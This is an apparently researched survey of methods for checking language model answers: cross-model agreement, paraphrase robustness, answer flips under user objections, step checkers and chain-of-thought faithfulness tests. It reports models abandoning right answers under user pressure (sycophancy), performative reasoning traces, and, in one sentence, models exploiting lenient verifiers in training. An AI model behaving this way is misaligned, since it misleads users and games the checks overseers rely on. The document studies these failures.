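One way to detect stable errors is to ask a different model. Two models with different training data are less likely to share a mistake than two samples from the same model. In Naser's data, 16.5% of the titles given by only one of the ten models matched a record, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more.

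The models need to be reasonably independent for this to work. Naser measured the overlap between two models' lists by dividing the number of titles they shared by the number of distinct titles across both lists. The overlap was between 0.15 and 0.25 for most pairs, but it was 0.54 for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which come from the same developer. Agreement between those two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between models from different companies.

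A consensus filter also favours famous papers. The works that Naser's models cited correctly had a median of 359 to about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields. Several models will probably name the same classic, but a good paper with 40 citations may appear in only one model's list and be discarded. This matters little to someone who wants standard references, but a researcher doing a thorough literature review would lose many of the papers that are hardest to find by other means.

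Tan and colleagues built a cross-model probe that also uses the hidden states of a second model as it processes the same answer. The probe improved the detection of stable errors, which all four standard methods they tested detected poorly. It needs full access to the second model but does not need a database. Another approach is to change the prompt between samples, so that a model has to reach the answer from different starting points.

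A second model is less useful for checking a citation like Williamson and Piattoeva's. If both models learned from pages that repeat it, they may agree on it, and the second model's hidden states may resemble those for a real work. The contents pages of the journal named in the citation are better evidence, because repetition in other papers doesn't change them.

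## Does an answer hold when the wording or context changes?

Resampling repeats a question word for word. A tester can also reword the question, put an unrelated sentence in front of it, or challenge the model after it has answered. Even strong models fail some of these tests. When researchers reworded short factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, it no longer gave the right answer to about one in nine. If the answer changes, that is a reason to doubt it, but the change does not show which answer is right. Some of the reported instability also comes from rewordings that accidentally changed the question's meaning.

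### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

The tester has to know in advance how a change to the prompt should affect the answer. Suppose the prompt is "Work on the Eastmere bridge began in 1929 and took two years. Was it finished by 1932?" The right answer is yes.

| Change | New prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Builders started the Eastmere bridge in 1929 and needed two years. Had they completed it by 1932?" | Yes |
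| Irrelevant context | "Many towns have a river", then the original prompt | Yes |
| Reordered premises | "The Eastmere bridge took two years to build. Work began in 1929. Was it finished by 1932?" | Yes |
| New names and numbers | "Work on the Halden bridge began in 1946 and took five years. Was it finished by 1952?" | Yes, by the same method |
| Unsupported challenge | "I don't think that's right", after the model has answered | Yes |
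| Negation | The same facts, then "Was it still unfinished in 1932?" | No |
| Reversal | The same facts, then "Did 1932 come before the year it was finished?" | No |

A tester needs both changes that should leave the answer alone and changes that should alter it. Only negation and reversal would expose a model that answered "yes" to everything, and only a paraphrase would expose one that switched its answer whenever the wording changed.

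Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used opposite questions to test eleven frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The models read short moral stories, and the researchers asked both "was the action wrong?" and "was the action acceptable?" A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of these, so any preference for the word itself shows up as

yes bias = share of "yes" to "wrong?" + share of "yes" to "acceptable?" − 1

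If a model answers "yes" to 60% of the "wrong?" questions and 20% of the "acceptable?" questions, the bias is −0.2, or 20 percentage points towards "no". The bias was at most 6.6 points in either direction when nobody challenged the model. When a user claimed to be certain of the opposite verdict, the bias moved towards "no" by up to 26.4 points (in Claude Sonnet 4.6). If a test included only one of the two questions, part of that shift would look like a change of moral judgment.

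### A neutral sentence before the question

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu and colleagues propose a score called Cross-Contextual Consistency, or C3. It measures how much a model's answers change when a neutral sentence precedes the question. For a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, one such sentence was "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career."

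GPT-4.1 writes the sentences, which have to stay on the general topic without supporting or contradicting any answer. The researchers discard any that are too similar to earlier ones. They then sample 30 answers to the original question and 30 with the added sentences, and a smaller model decides which answers are equivalent. The score is

C3 = 1 − distance between the two sets of answers

with the distance scaled to run from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues use a distance called maximum mean discrepancy, which can also compare long free-form answers. Total variation distance is simpler and illustrates the idea:

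distance = ½ × Σ |share without the sentence − share with it|

Suppose nine of ten answers to the original question give 1931 and one gives 1929. When a neutral sentence is added before the question, five answers give 1931 and five give 1929. The distance between the two sets of answers is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, so C3 is 0.6.

C3 can be high even when the answers disagree with one another. If half of them were 1931 and half 1929 in both conditions, the distance would be 0 and C3 would be 1, although resampling would show that the model's answers were inconsistent.

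The table gives AUROCs averaged over 16 models, for C3 and for two simpler measures of agreement.

| Questions | Repeating the prompt | Paraphrasing it | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
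| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| MMLU high school statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |

C3 does best throughout, but its lead over repetition is often small and it requires 60 answers per question. On the statistics questions, it is only slightly better than chance. It beat repetition on those questions for 12 of the 16 models, and its AUROC ranged from 0.493 for GPT-4.1-nano to 0.793 for the largest Llama model. Wu and colleagues found that models gave stable wrong answers to many of these questions, which both C3 and resampling miss.

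By one measure, C3 was also worse than repetition and paraphrasing at flagging wrong answers in biographies. Its area under the precision-recall curve for wrong answers (roughly the average precision of the flags over all levels of recall) was 0.701, against 0.731 for repetition and 0.716 for paraphrasing. C3 did best on this measure for the other five sets of questions.

Paraphrasing did worse than plain repetition on all six sets. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the paraphrasing model, which sometimes changes the meaning of the question, so a correct answer to the new question looks inconsistent. Adding a sentence avoids this problem by leaving the question intact, but the added sentence can still influence the answer. In one of their examples, a remark about tourists visiting a castle comes before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace and might well distract the model.

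They checked for this by counting right answers to the statistics questions with and without the added sentences. Across 26 models, the difference centred on zero, so the sentences did not help or harm the models on average. As they acknowledge, this does not prove that each sentence is neutral, because the average would also be zero if half the sentences helped and half did equal harm.

### Rewording the question

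Even a careful paraphrase can change a question's meaning. In an earlier example, the original question was when the Eastmere bridge opened, and the paraphrase was when traffic first crossed it. Builders' carts might have crossed it in 1929, before it opened, which would make 1929 the right answer to the paraphrase.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, filtered their paraphrases to reduce this problem. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several versions of each question, and the team dropped those that shared too many words with the original. They kept a remaining version only if GPT-4.1-mini judged that it asked for the same information as the original and an entailment model found that the two implied each other. People checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filter in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

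The team tested 13 models from 2025 or earlier on four datasets. They turned off random sampling, so a change in the answer pointed to the wording as the cause. The flip rate below is the share of originally correct answers that were no longer correct when the team took the most common result across the wordings.

| Dataset | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
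| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11.3% | 32.6% | 40.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 5.8% | 10.7% | 4.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.9% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 4.4% | 4.4% | 2.1% |

Long reasoning seems to help with mathematics and misconceptions. The increase on SimpleQA means little, because Qwen3-32B answered only about 43 of those questions correctly without long reasoning and 32 with it.

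Overall accuracy does not show most of this instability. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording and 38.4% by majority vote over the different wordings. But by the published rates, about 45 answers changed from right to wrong under the majority vote, and about 46 changed from wrong to right. A tester who knew only that the original and majority answers disagreed would have good reason to look the answer up, but no reason to prefer either one.

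When a question is reworded, a model that had answered it correctly may decline to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o lost 31.9% of its right answers, but its wrong answers also fell from 24% to 18% of all questions, while the share it declined to answer rose from 56% to 66%.

Faghih and colleagues also report how often a model is right in every wording, a measure for which faulty paraphrases are a more serious problem. GPT-4.1 got 94% of the GSM8K questions right as first worded, but only 70% right in all wordings. On this dataset, people agreed with the filter 92.4% of the time, and each question had about 8.4 paraphrases. If the 7.6% of paraphrases where people disagreed with the filter did change the question, and these faults were spread at random, about half of the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase (1 − 0.924^8.4 ≈ 0.49), which would be more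 than enough to explain the drop.

There is other evidence that faulty paraphrases played a part. Average accuracy on the GSM8K paraphrases fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for all 13 models, strong and weak, as one would expect if some paraphrases were faulty. When the team also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, agreement with people rose to about 97.7%. The share of questions on which GPT-4.1's original result differed from the majority fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and for GPT-4.1-mini from 2.7% to 1.4%. For the smallest Qwen3 model, it stayed high, moving from 17.7% to 18.8%.

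Substantial instability remains under the stricter filter, especially in weaker models, so the team's main conclusion holds. But for strong models, much of the instability measured on school mathematics may come from the test itself. The flip rates in the table are more trustworthy than the figures for answering correctly in every wording, because a single bad paraphrase rarely changes a majority.

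If a model answers a question correctly in one wording but not another, having it paraphrase the question before answering may help. Faghih and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, and the share of correct answers rose for six of seven models. For GPT-3.5, it rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because the model declined far fewer questions. For GPT-4.1, the share of correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points, with almost no increase in wrong answers.

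### New names and numbers

A model may have seen a public test question and its answer during training. Changing the names and numbers makes it less likely that a memorised answer will be right. For example, "Clara buys 12 boxes of 6 rivets and uses 20. How many are left?" might become "Omar buys 45 boxes of 18 rivets and uses 137. How many are left?" The method stays the same, but the answer changes from 52 to 673.

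GSM-Symbolic (2024), the best-known test of this kind, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each. All 25 models tested tended to do worse on the variants, which the paper took as evidence that language models have limited ability to reason logically.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of those models. They point out that results on 50 variants of one problem are not independent, because a model that does poorly on a problem will probably do poorly on its variants too. They found a significant change in accuracy for only 8 of the 20 models when they used a statistical method that gave each template its own difficulty.

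Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although GSM-Symbolic had reported no significant increase. The rivet example has the same fault, since 45 × 18 is harder to calculate than 12 × 6. Once the researchers allowed for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For one model, phi-2, it also disappeared when the model wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer, which suggests that phi-2 struggled with the arithmetic rather than with working out the method.

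This weakens the original claim but doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. Because the comparison used only 100 original problems, the test could easily miss a drop of a few points. For two of the eight models, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than reliance on patterns learned in training.

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats the original interpretation that new names and numbers significantly reduce performance. *LPDS* (2026) builds on the same templates, adding more names and objects but keeping the number ranges, so a comparison of its variants with the original GSM8K problems could have the same flaw. Small models do still score lower on the variants. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports this for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, even after extra training that raised one of them from 52.9% to 79.6% on GSM-Symbolic.

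GSM-Symbolic scores for the frontier models of 2026 are hard to find, so it is unclear how much changing the names and numbers in a problem still affects them. The nearest evidence comes from Faghih and colleagues, who found that Qwen3-32B with long reasoning lost 2.5% of its right answers when GSM8K problems were paraphrased. But paraphrasing doesn't change the numbers, so a model that had memorised an answer could still get it right.

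### Challenging the answer

In these tests, a model answers a question, a user objects without giving a reason, and the model answers again. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models replaced 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers with wrong ones after such objections, but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers.

This imbalance seems to shrink in larger models. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) covers eight models from two families, and the two rates became about equal at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Objections can still lower accuracy when the rates are equal. If a model has 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and an objection reverses 20% of each, it loses 18 right answers and gains two.

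The same paper shows that results can depend on what counts as a flip. A model may give up a right answer without committing to another, for example by saying it is no longer sure. For one small Qwen model, counting such replies as flips changed whether emotional appeals or plain objections looked more damaging, but the difference between the two was statistically significant only when those replies were excluded.

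A flip rate also needs a baseline, because some answers change whenever the question is repeated. Huang and Zhang replay each conversation with and without the user's objection, then subtract the flip rate without the objection from the rate with it. On longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers with no objection, and a plain flip rate would wrongly count those changes as effects of the objection.

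Even with a baseline, no single score describes how easily a user can get a model to change its answer. In the tests on moral stories, the models that changed their answers most when a user stated the opposite opinion were not the ones that did so most when a user merely questioned the answer. The two rankings had an average correlation of about zero. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5-mini's flip rate by 38.1 points, and a mild challenge raised it by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Claude Opus 5's flip rate hardly changed in either case.

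Huang and Zhang also compared these flips with resampling. The models changed their verdicts much more often on stories where their repeated answers had been divided, but agreement among repeated answers did not guarantee stability. On some stories, Claude Sonnet 5 had given the same verdict 21 times out of 21, which resampling alone would have rated as certain, yet a user's opinion still raised its flip rate on those stories by 17.5 points.

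The moral stories have no agreed right answers, so they measure only changes in a model's answers. Huang and Zhang therefore ran the test on arithmetic problems too, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved very differently.

- When a user stated a wrong or right opposing answer with fair confidence, Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. Under most of the politely worded objections, it wrote out a new calculation in 70% to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% when nobody objected, and most of those calculations ended at the right answer.
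- Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. When it showed no new calculation, it switched sides 98% of the time.

A flip rate alone would count changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right as instability, although an objection made Sonnet 4.6 more accurate. A better test would report the number of each separately.

It is debatable whether a model should keep its answer when a user challenges it without support. If users who object are right more often than chance, an objection is weak evidence of an error and a good reason to check the calculation. *Who Flips?* (2026) removes the social pressure by showing models an argument for a wrong option without any sign that a user disagrees. However, adding an argument is not a neutral change, since a persuasive one might reasonably sway someone who cannot check it.

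Longer conversations reveal changes that a single objection would miss. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) challenged reasoning models eight times in a row and found 94 conversations in which Claude 4.5 switched back and forth between answers. The paper attributes this to "reasoning fatigue" and notes that it also counted 94 cases of fatigue. But it used switching back and forth as one sign of fatigue, so the matching counts are not independent evidence for that explanation.

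The written reasoning does not always change with the answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found that Qwen3 reasoning models under repeated pressure sometimes reached the right answer in their reasoning and then gave a wrong one. A reader who checked the reasoning in these cases could still recover the right answer, while a count of flips would show only that the answer changed. The evidence comes mainly from one family of models, and a language model judged what each piece of reasoning concluded.

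## How are the steps of an argument checked one by one?

A model can also reach a right answer by wrong reasoning, and a test that checks only the final answer misses the error. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked mathematicians to check solutions from twelve Qwen and Llama models. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on school problems from GSM8K and 18.8% on competition problems from MATH. The shares were 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, two harder sets.

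An answer can be correct despite a wrong step, either because a second mistake cancels the first or because the answer does not depend on that step. The model may also guess correctly and write steps that do not support the guess. (Whether the steps caused the answer is a separate question.) A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so only its steps can be checked.

Even rare errors add up in a long argument. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, a 30-step argument has a 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, chance of being error-free. A single early error can spoil the conclusion because later steps build on it.

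However, errors in different steps are probably not independent. A model that misreads a problem may get several steps in a row wrong, but it may get none wrong on an easy problem. It can also correct its own mistakes. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts graded every step of solutions to olympiad problems, and Claude Sonnet 4 got just over half of its steps right. If its errors had been independent, fewer than 1% of nine-step solutions would have been entirely correct, but 4 of its 72 solutions (5.6%) were. Some of this clustering comes from the grading rule, which counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake. Still, when errors cluster, more arguments contain none, so 55% is probably too low for a model that averages 98% per step.

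### Where a step begins and what it depends on

Most software that splits an argument into steps starts a new step at every blank line. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, point out that this can break up a piece of code or a long derivation, and that it works badly on models that rarely leave blank lines. They split only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence. Zheng and colleagues had a language model insert the breaks, and discarded any solution whose final answer changed in the process. As with splitting factual prose into claims, the length of the pieces affects the score, because a long step is more likely to contain an error than a short one.

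Take this problem and solution, both invented:

> A crew fits 40 metres of railing on the Eastmere bridge in 5 days. From then on, it works 25% faster. How many days does the whole 160 metres take?
>
> 1. At first the crew fits 40 ÷ 5 = 8 metres a day.
> 2. Working 25% faster, it fits 8 × 1.25 = 10 metres a day.
> 3. The remaining 120 metres take 120 ÷ 10 = 14 days.
> 4. The whole railing takes 5 + 14 = 19 days.

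The error is in step 3, which should give 12 days, so the right total is 17. Step 4 adds correctly but uses the wrong number from step 3. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first wrong step, so they don't have to decide whether a step like step 4 is wrong. Pandit and colleagues would mark both steps as wrong. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, mark every step after the first error as wrong, even one that does not depend on that error. The same checker output can therefore score differently on different benchmarks.

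The miscalculation in step 3 is the easiest kind of fault to find because it is visible from that step alone. The table lists three other faults the same solution might have contained.

| Fault | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalculation | "120 ÷ 10 = 14" | The step alone |
| False premise | "The railing is 200 metres long, so 160 ÷ 10 = 16 days remain." | The problem, which gives 160 metres in all |
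| Invalid inference | "It works 25% faster, so each metre takes 25% less time." | The meaning of "25% faster" (each metre takes 20% less time) |
| Contradiction with an earlier step | "At 8 metres a day, the remaining 120 metres take 15 days." | Step 2, which gives 10 metres a day |

A step can also be true but lack a justification. Zheng and colleagues count this as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues always count it. In their collection of proofs, an unjustified assumption was the most common first error.

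### One error, three checkers

A trained step checker, usually called a process reward model, learns from labelled steps and gives each new step a score. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error. On the railing problem, the scores might be 0.97, 0.93, 0.21 and 0.18, so this rule would correctly identify step 3 as the error, but without showing why it is wrong.

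People can label the steps, as in PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 labelled steps. A cheaper method is to have a model continue the solution from each step many times, then label the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. Zheng and colleagues argue that this produces bad labels on hard problems, where right answers often follow wrong steps.

A model judge receives the problem and the numbered steps, and can explain its verdict. Wang and colleagues require it to name the faulty step, describe the error, rate its severity and quote the passage. On the railing problem, it might report that 120 ÷ 10 is 12, not 14. In one of their real examples, a solution claimed that all roots of a certain equation other than 1 have an absolute value below 1. The judge gave a counterexample that a reader can check in seconds: the simplest case, r² + r − 2 = 0, has −2 as a root.

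Wang and colleagues scored only the step numbers, so the explanations could be wrong more often than the scores suggest. To test whether explanations help, they had a model retry 877 solutions that the judges had flagged. It got 76.2% right with the explanations and severity ratings, and 71.2% with only the step numbers.

An executable check translates each step into a statement that a program can evaluate. For the railing, 40 ÷ 5 = 8, 8 × 1.25 = 10 and 5 + 14 = 19 are true and 120 ÷ 10 = 14 is false, so the program flags only step 3. It would miss the other three faults in the table, because 160 ÷ 10 = 16, 8 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 10.67 and 120 ÷ 8 = 15 are correct. The check can catch these faults only if the translation also includes the facts of the problem, the meaning of "25% faster" and the results of earlier steps.

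### ProcessBench and its successors

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions. Three experts looked for the first wrong step in each, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same verdict. The team discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed, which probably makes the benchmark easier than ordinary use. The score combines the share of faulty solutions in which the checker names the right step with the share of sound solutions that it passes:

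score = 2 × accuracy on faulty × accuracy on sound ÷ (accuracy on faulty + accuracy on sound)

Zheng and colleagues call this F1, although it does not use precision. The 2024 results are no longer current, but they are a useful baseline for later ones.

| Checker | Type | Test year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Trained | 2024 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | Trained | 2024 | 56.5 |
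| GPT-4o | Model judge | 2024 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini | Model judge | 2024 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Trained | 2025 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | Trained | 2026 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Model judge | 2026 | 79.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Model judge | 2026 | 84.9 |

Trained checkers have improved a great deal, but none of the 2026 models matches o1-mini's score from 2024. The newer models are probably not worse at mathematics. The two teams used different prompts, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labels may be wrong. Differing standards of justification may also matter. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that these explain most of the gap between their own trained checker, which scores 74.9, and the one trained on PRM800K. Near the top of the table, a difference of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one checker is better.

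*Hard2Verify* is a harder test than ProcessBench. It contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in these solutions. At finding the first wrong step, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5, compared with 58.0. GPT-5 scored highest, at 69.7.

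The weak checkers failed because they passed almost every step. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then asserted it in general, and an open model judging the solution accepted the step. GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when Pandit and colleagues instructed it to label every step and took the first one it labelled wrong as its answer, but some weaker models did worse this way.

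Newer models have not clearly improved on GPT-5. On the easier task of labelling all steps, GPT-5 scored 85.8 in 2025. Wang and colleagues measured 85.3 for GPT-5.4 with the original prompt and 83.9 with a more detailed one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. About 82% of the steps it flagged were actually wrong, but it caught only 62.5% of the wrong steps.

Combining several judges can recover some of the missed errors. Debating or merging the findings of three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a cheaper open model, produced scores up to 12 points higher than those of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. This cost 8% to 16% as much as using Opus. But Pandit and colleagues gained almost nothing from majority votes among quick attempts by a smaller version of gpt-oss-120b. This is probably because a majority vote discards an error that only one attempt found, while a debate can keep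 it.

There is less evidence outside mathematics. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested models on 100 chains of symbolic reasoning with 7 to 10 steps each. The best model, Gemini 3.1, judged 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first unsupported step in only 82.5% of the chains. DeltaBench, which Wang and colleagues also used, has 1,236 examples, including some from science, programming and general reasoning. *SAPO* (2026) provides 1,499 programming examples, but their labels come from GPT-4o, which scored only 79.2 on the easiest part of ProcessBench.

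### How false alarms accumulate

False alarms accumulate over the steps of an argument as they do over the references in a paper. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of sound steps and its mistakes are independent, it flags at least one step in 64% of sound 20-step arguments (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Lowering that share to 5% would require a false positive rate of about 0.26% per step. The share is lower if the mistakes cluster.

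GPT-4o's results on ProcessBench illustrate how quickly false alarms add up. The model reported an error in 42% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7 steps. A false positive rate of only 6% per step would produce that figure if the mistakes were independent. o1-mini reported an error in 4.4% of these solutions.

A threshold that works on one kind of problem may fail on another. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold for Skywork-PRM-7B on GSM8K, where the checker wrongly flagged 17% of sound solutions. At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 68% of sound solutions from OlympiadBench. These solutions are longer, but if the error rate per step had stayed the same, the extra length would have raised the share only to about 27%. The checker must therefore also have given sound steps lower scores on the harder problems. Choosing the best threshold for OlympiadBench raised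 the checker's benchmark score there only from 22.9 to 27.1.

Many false alarms may be acceptable when checking important proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) runs its checker eight times and accepts a proof only if every run does. Suppose each run misses 40% of flawed proofs and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. If the runs were independent, the full check would accept only 0.07% of flawed proofs but reject 34% of sound ones. In practice, runs of the same model make some of the same mistakes, so the check would accept more flawed proofs and reject fewer sound ones than these figures suggest.

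Developers who use a checker's scores to train another model also have reason to prefer a strict checker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that models learned to exploit lenient checkers, while overly strict checkers only weakened the training. The evidence comes from small models (at most 4 billion parameters) and a narrow task about rules that permit or forbid an action.

### When the translation into formal language is wrong

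Formal checkers follow exact rules, but someone has to translate the prose into a formal language first. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean, a program that accepts a formal proof only if each step follows from what came before. Claude models wrote thousands of proofs in which every step appeared both in prose and in Lean's language. If Lean rejected a step, a second model decided whether the mathematics was wrong or only the Lean version.

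The team then had Claude Opus 5 look for errors in 99 of the proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Many of these 20 were probably sound arguments with a badly written Lean step. When Lean had rejected a step for a reason such as a rewrite in the wrong direction, Opus 5 considered the prose step sound in 103 of 120 cases. The team removed all proofs rejected for such reasons, but Opus 5 still judged 26 of 60 steps sound in the two most common classes of apparently mathematical error. Opus 5 also makes mistakes, but Lean's rejections are clearly weaker evidence about the prose than Lean's acceptances.

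Lean can also accept a bad step, because it checks the translation and not the prose. If a translator turns "each metre takes 25% less time" into 8 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 10.67, the formal step is correct and Lean accepts it, even though the inference in the prose is bad. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a model compare the two versions to catch this, so the result again depends on a model's judgment. Lean also allows a placeholder where a proof is missing, and one of the training proofs labelled correct contains it.

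Formal checks work best on long algebra. In one proof, Lean rejected an identity because a single coefficient was wrong, an error that a small trained checker missed. Formal checks can also catch an argument that stops too early. Another proof in the collection establishes an inequality, defines a sum in step 19 and ends without reaching the theorem. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol all accepted every step. Each step may well be correct on its own, so a checker also has to check whether the last step states the theorem.

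### Paraphrastic probing

Rewording the question can help locate the point where a solution goes wrong. Shi, Guo and colleagues presented this method, called paraphrastic probing, in *Finding the Cracks* (February 2026). They use it to look for critical tokens, after which a model almost never recovers. By their definition, continuations from a critical token reach the right answer less than about 5% of the time, and continuations from later tokens also rarely succeed.

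In one example, 7,000 of 10,000 spectators are men, and the rest include five times as many children as women. The model began to calculate the number of women, subtracted 7,000 from 10,000, and concluded that there were 3,000 women and 15,000 children. When the researchers replaced the word for women with "remaining" at the critical point, the model correctly found 500 women and 2,500 children.

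Finding such tokens by trying every position takes many continuations. Paraphrastic probing is quicker:

1. The model answers the original question, and the software saves the reasoning.
2. The model writes three or four paraphrases of the question.
3. The software puts each paraphrase in front of the saved reasoning and computes which token the model would now consider most likely at each position.
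4. Where that token differs from the saved one, the software subtracts the saved token's probability from the new one's. The largest difference marks the critical token.

For example, if the model gave "remaining" a probability of 0.6 and "women" 0.1 under a paraphrase, the difference would be 0.5. The method then tries ten tokens at the chosen position, completes the solution under each wording of the question, and picks the answer that is most consistent across the wordings.

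The table gives the percentage of right answers for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

| Questions | One attempt | Majority of 48 attempts | Same method, random token | Critical token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.4 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 88.2 |
| MATH-500 | 31.0 | 37.8 | 42.1 | 50.0 |
| ARC (science questions) | 58.9 | 60.8 | 75.7 | 88.3 |

Choosing the token by probing clearly helps, but more than half of the gain on MATH-500 and ARC remains when the position is chosen at random. That part must come from trying alternatives and comparing the answers across wordings. Gains were smaller for some other models. Mistral-7B improved from 12.2% to 14.6% on MATH-500, and Qwen3-32B improved from 30% to 40% on a 2024 competition, or about three more problems out of 30. On the easier sets, the method took six to eight times as long as a single attempt.

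These are gains in answering questions. Shi and colleagues do not report how often the method finds the step that a person would mark as wrong, and critical tokens often differ from the errors that people mark. The closest results to a detection test come from comparing answers across five paraphrases of GSM8K questions. More than 90% of right answers matched the answer to at least one paraphrase, compared with about 30% of wrong answers.

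## Do the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer?

A solution can pass every step check even though its steps had little to do with the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had to find the fastest of several runners. After the first step, the model gave its eventual answer a probability of 0.97. It then wrote ten more steps working out the runners' average speeds. All ten were correct, and none changed the probability by more than 0.03.

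The steps in that example still prove the answer, so a reader can rely on them however the model found it. How the model reached its answer matters more when the steps do not prove it. Suppose a doctor mentions a suspected diagnosis, and a model agrees, citing the patient's test results. If the model took the diagnosis from the doctor and then found reasons to fit it, its agreement is not an independent second opinion, even if every reason is true.

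Many researchers treat a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, as an explanation of the model. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 papers using chain of thought in the previous year treated it this way, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

### Changing the reasoning

No one can directly observe what determined an answer, so testers change something and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model writes "Work on the Eastmere bridge began in 1929. It took two years. The bridge therefore opened in 1931."

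| Test | Example | If the answer changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Ask for the answer after "Work began in 1929." | The missing steps affected the answer | The model can reach the answer without them |
| Inserted mistake | Change "two years" to "four years" and let the model continue | The altered step affected the answer | The model ignored the mistake or corrected it |
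| Rewording | "Builders started in 1929 and needed two years." | The exact wording mattered, or the rewording lost some of the meaning | The meaning was enough |
| Filler | Replace the reasoning with dots | The content of the reasoning affected the answer | The model did not need that content |
| Hint | Add "A professor thinks it was 1929" to the question | The hint probably affected the answer, so the reasoning should mention it | The hint had no visible effect, so there is nothing to mention |

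In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran all of these tests except the hint test on a 175-billion-parameter assistant. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Their score for reliance on the reasoning was roughly the share of answers that changed when they cut or altered it, averaged over all the points where they did so.

| Questions | Reliance, truncation | Reliance, inserted mistake | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
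|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 point |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 points |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 points |

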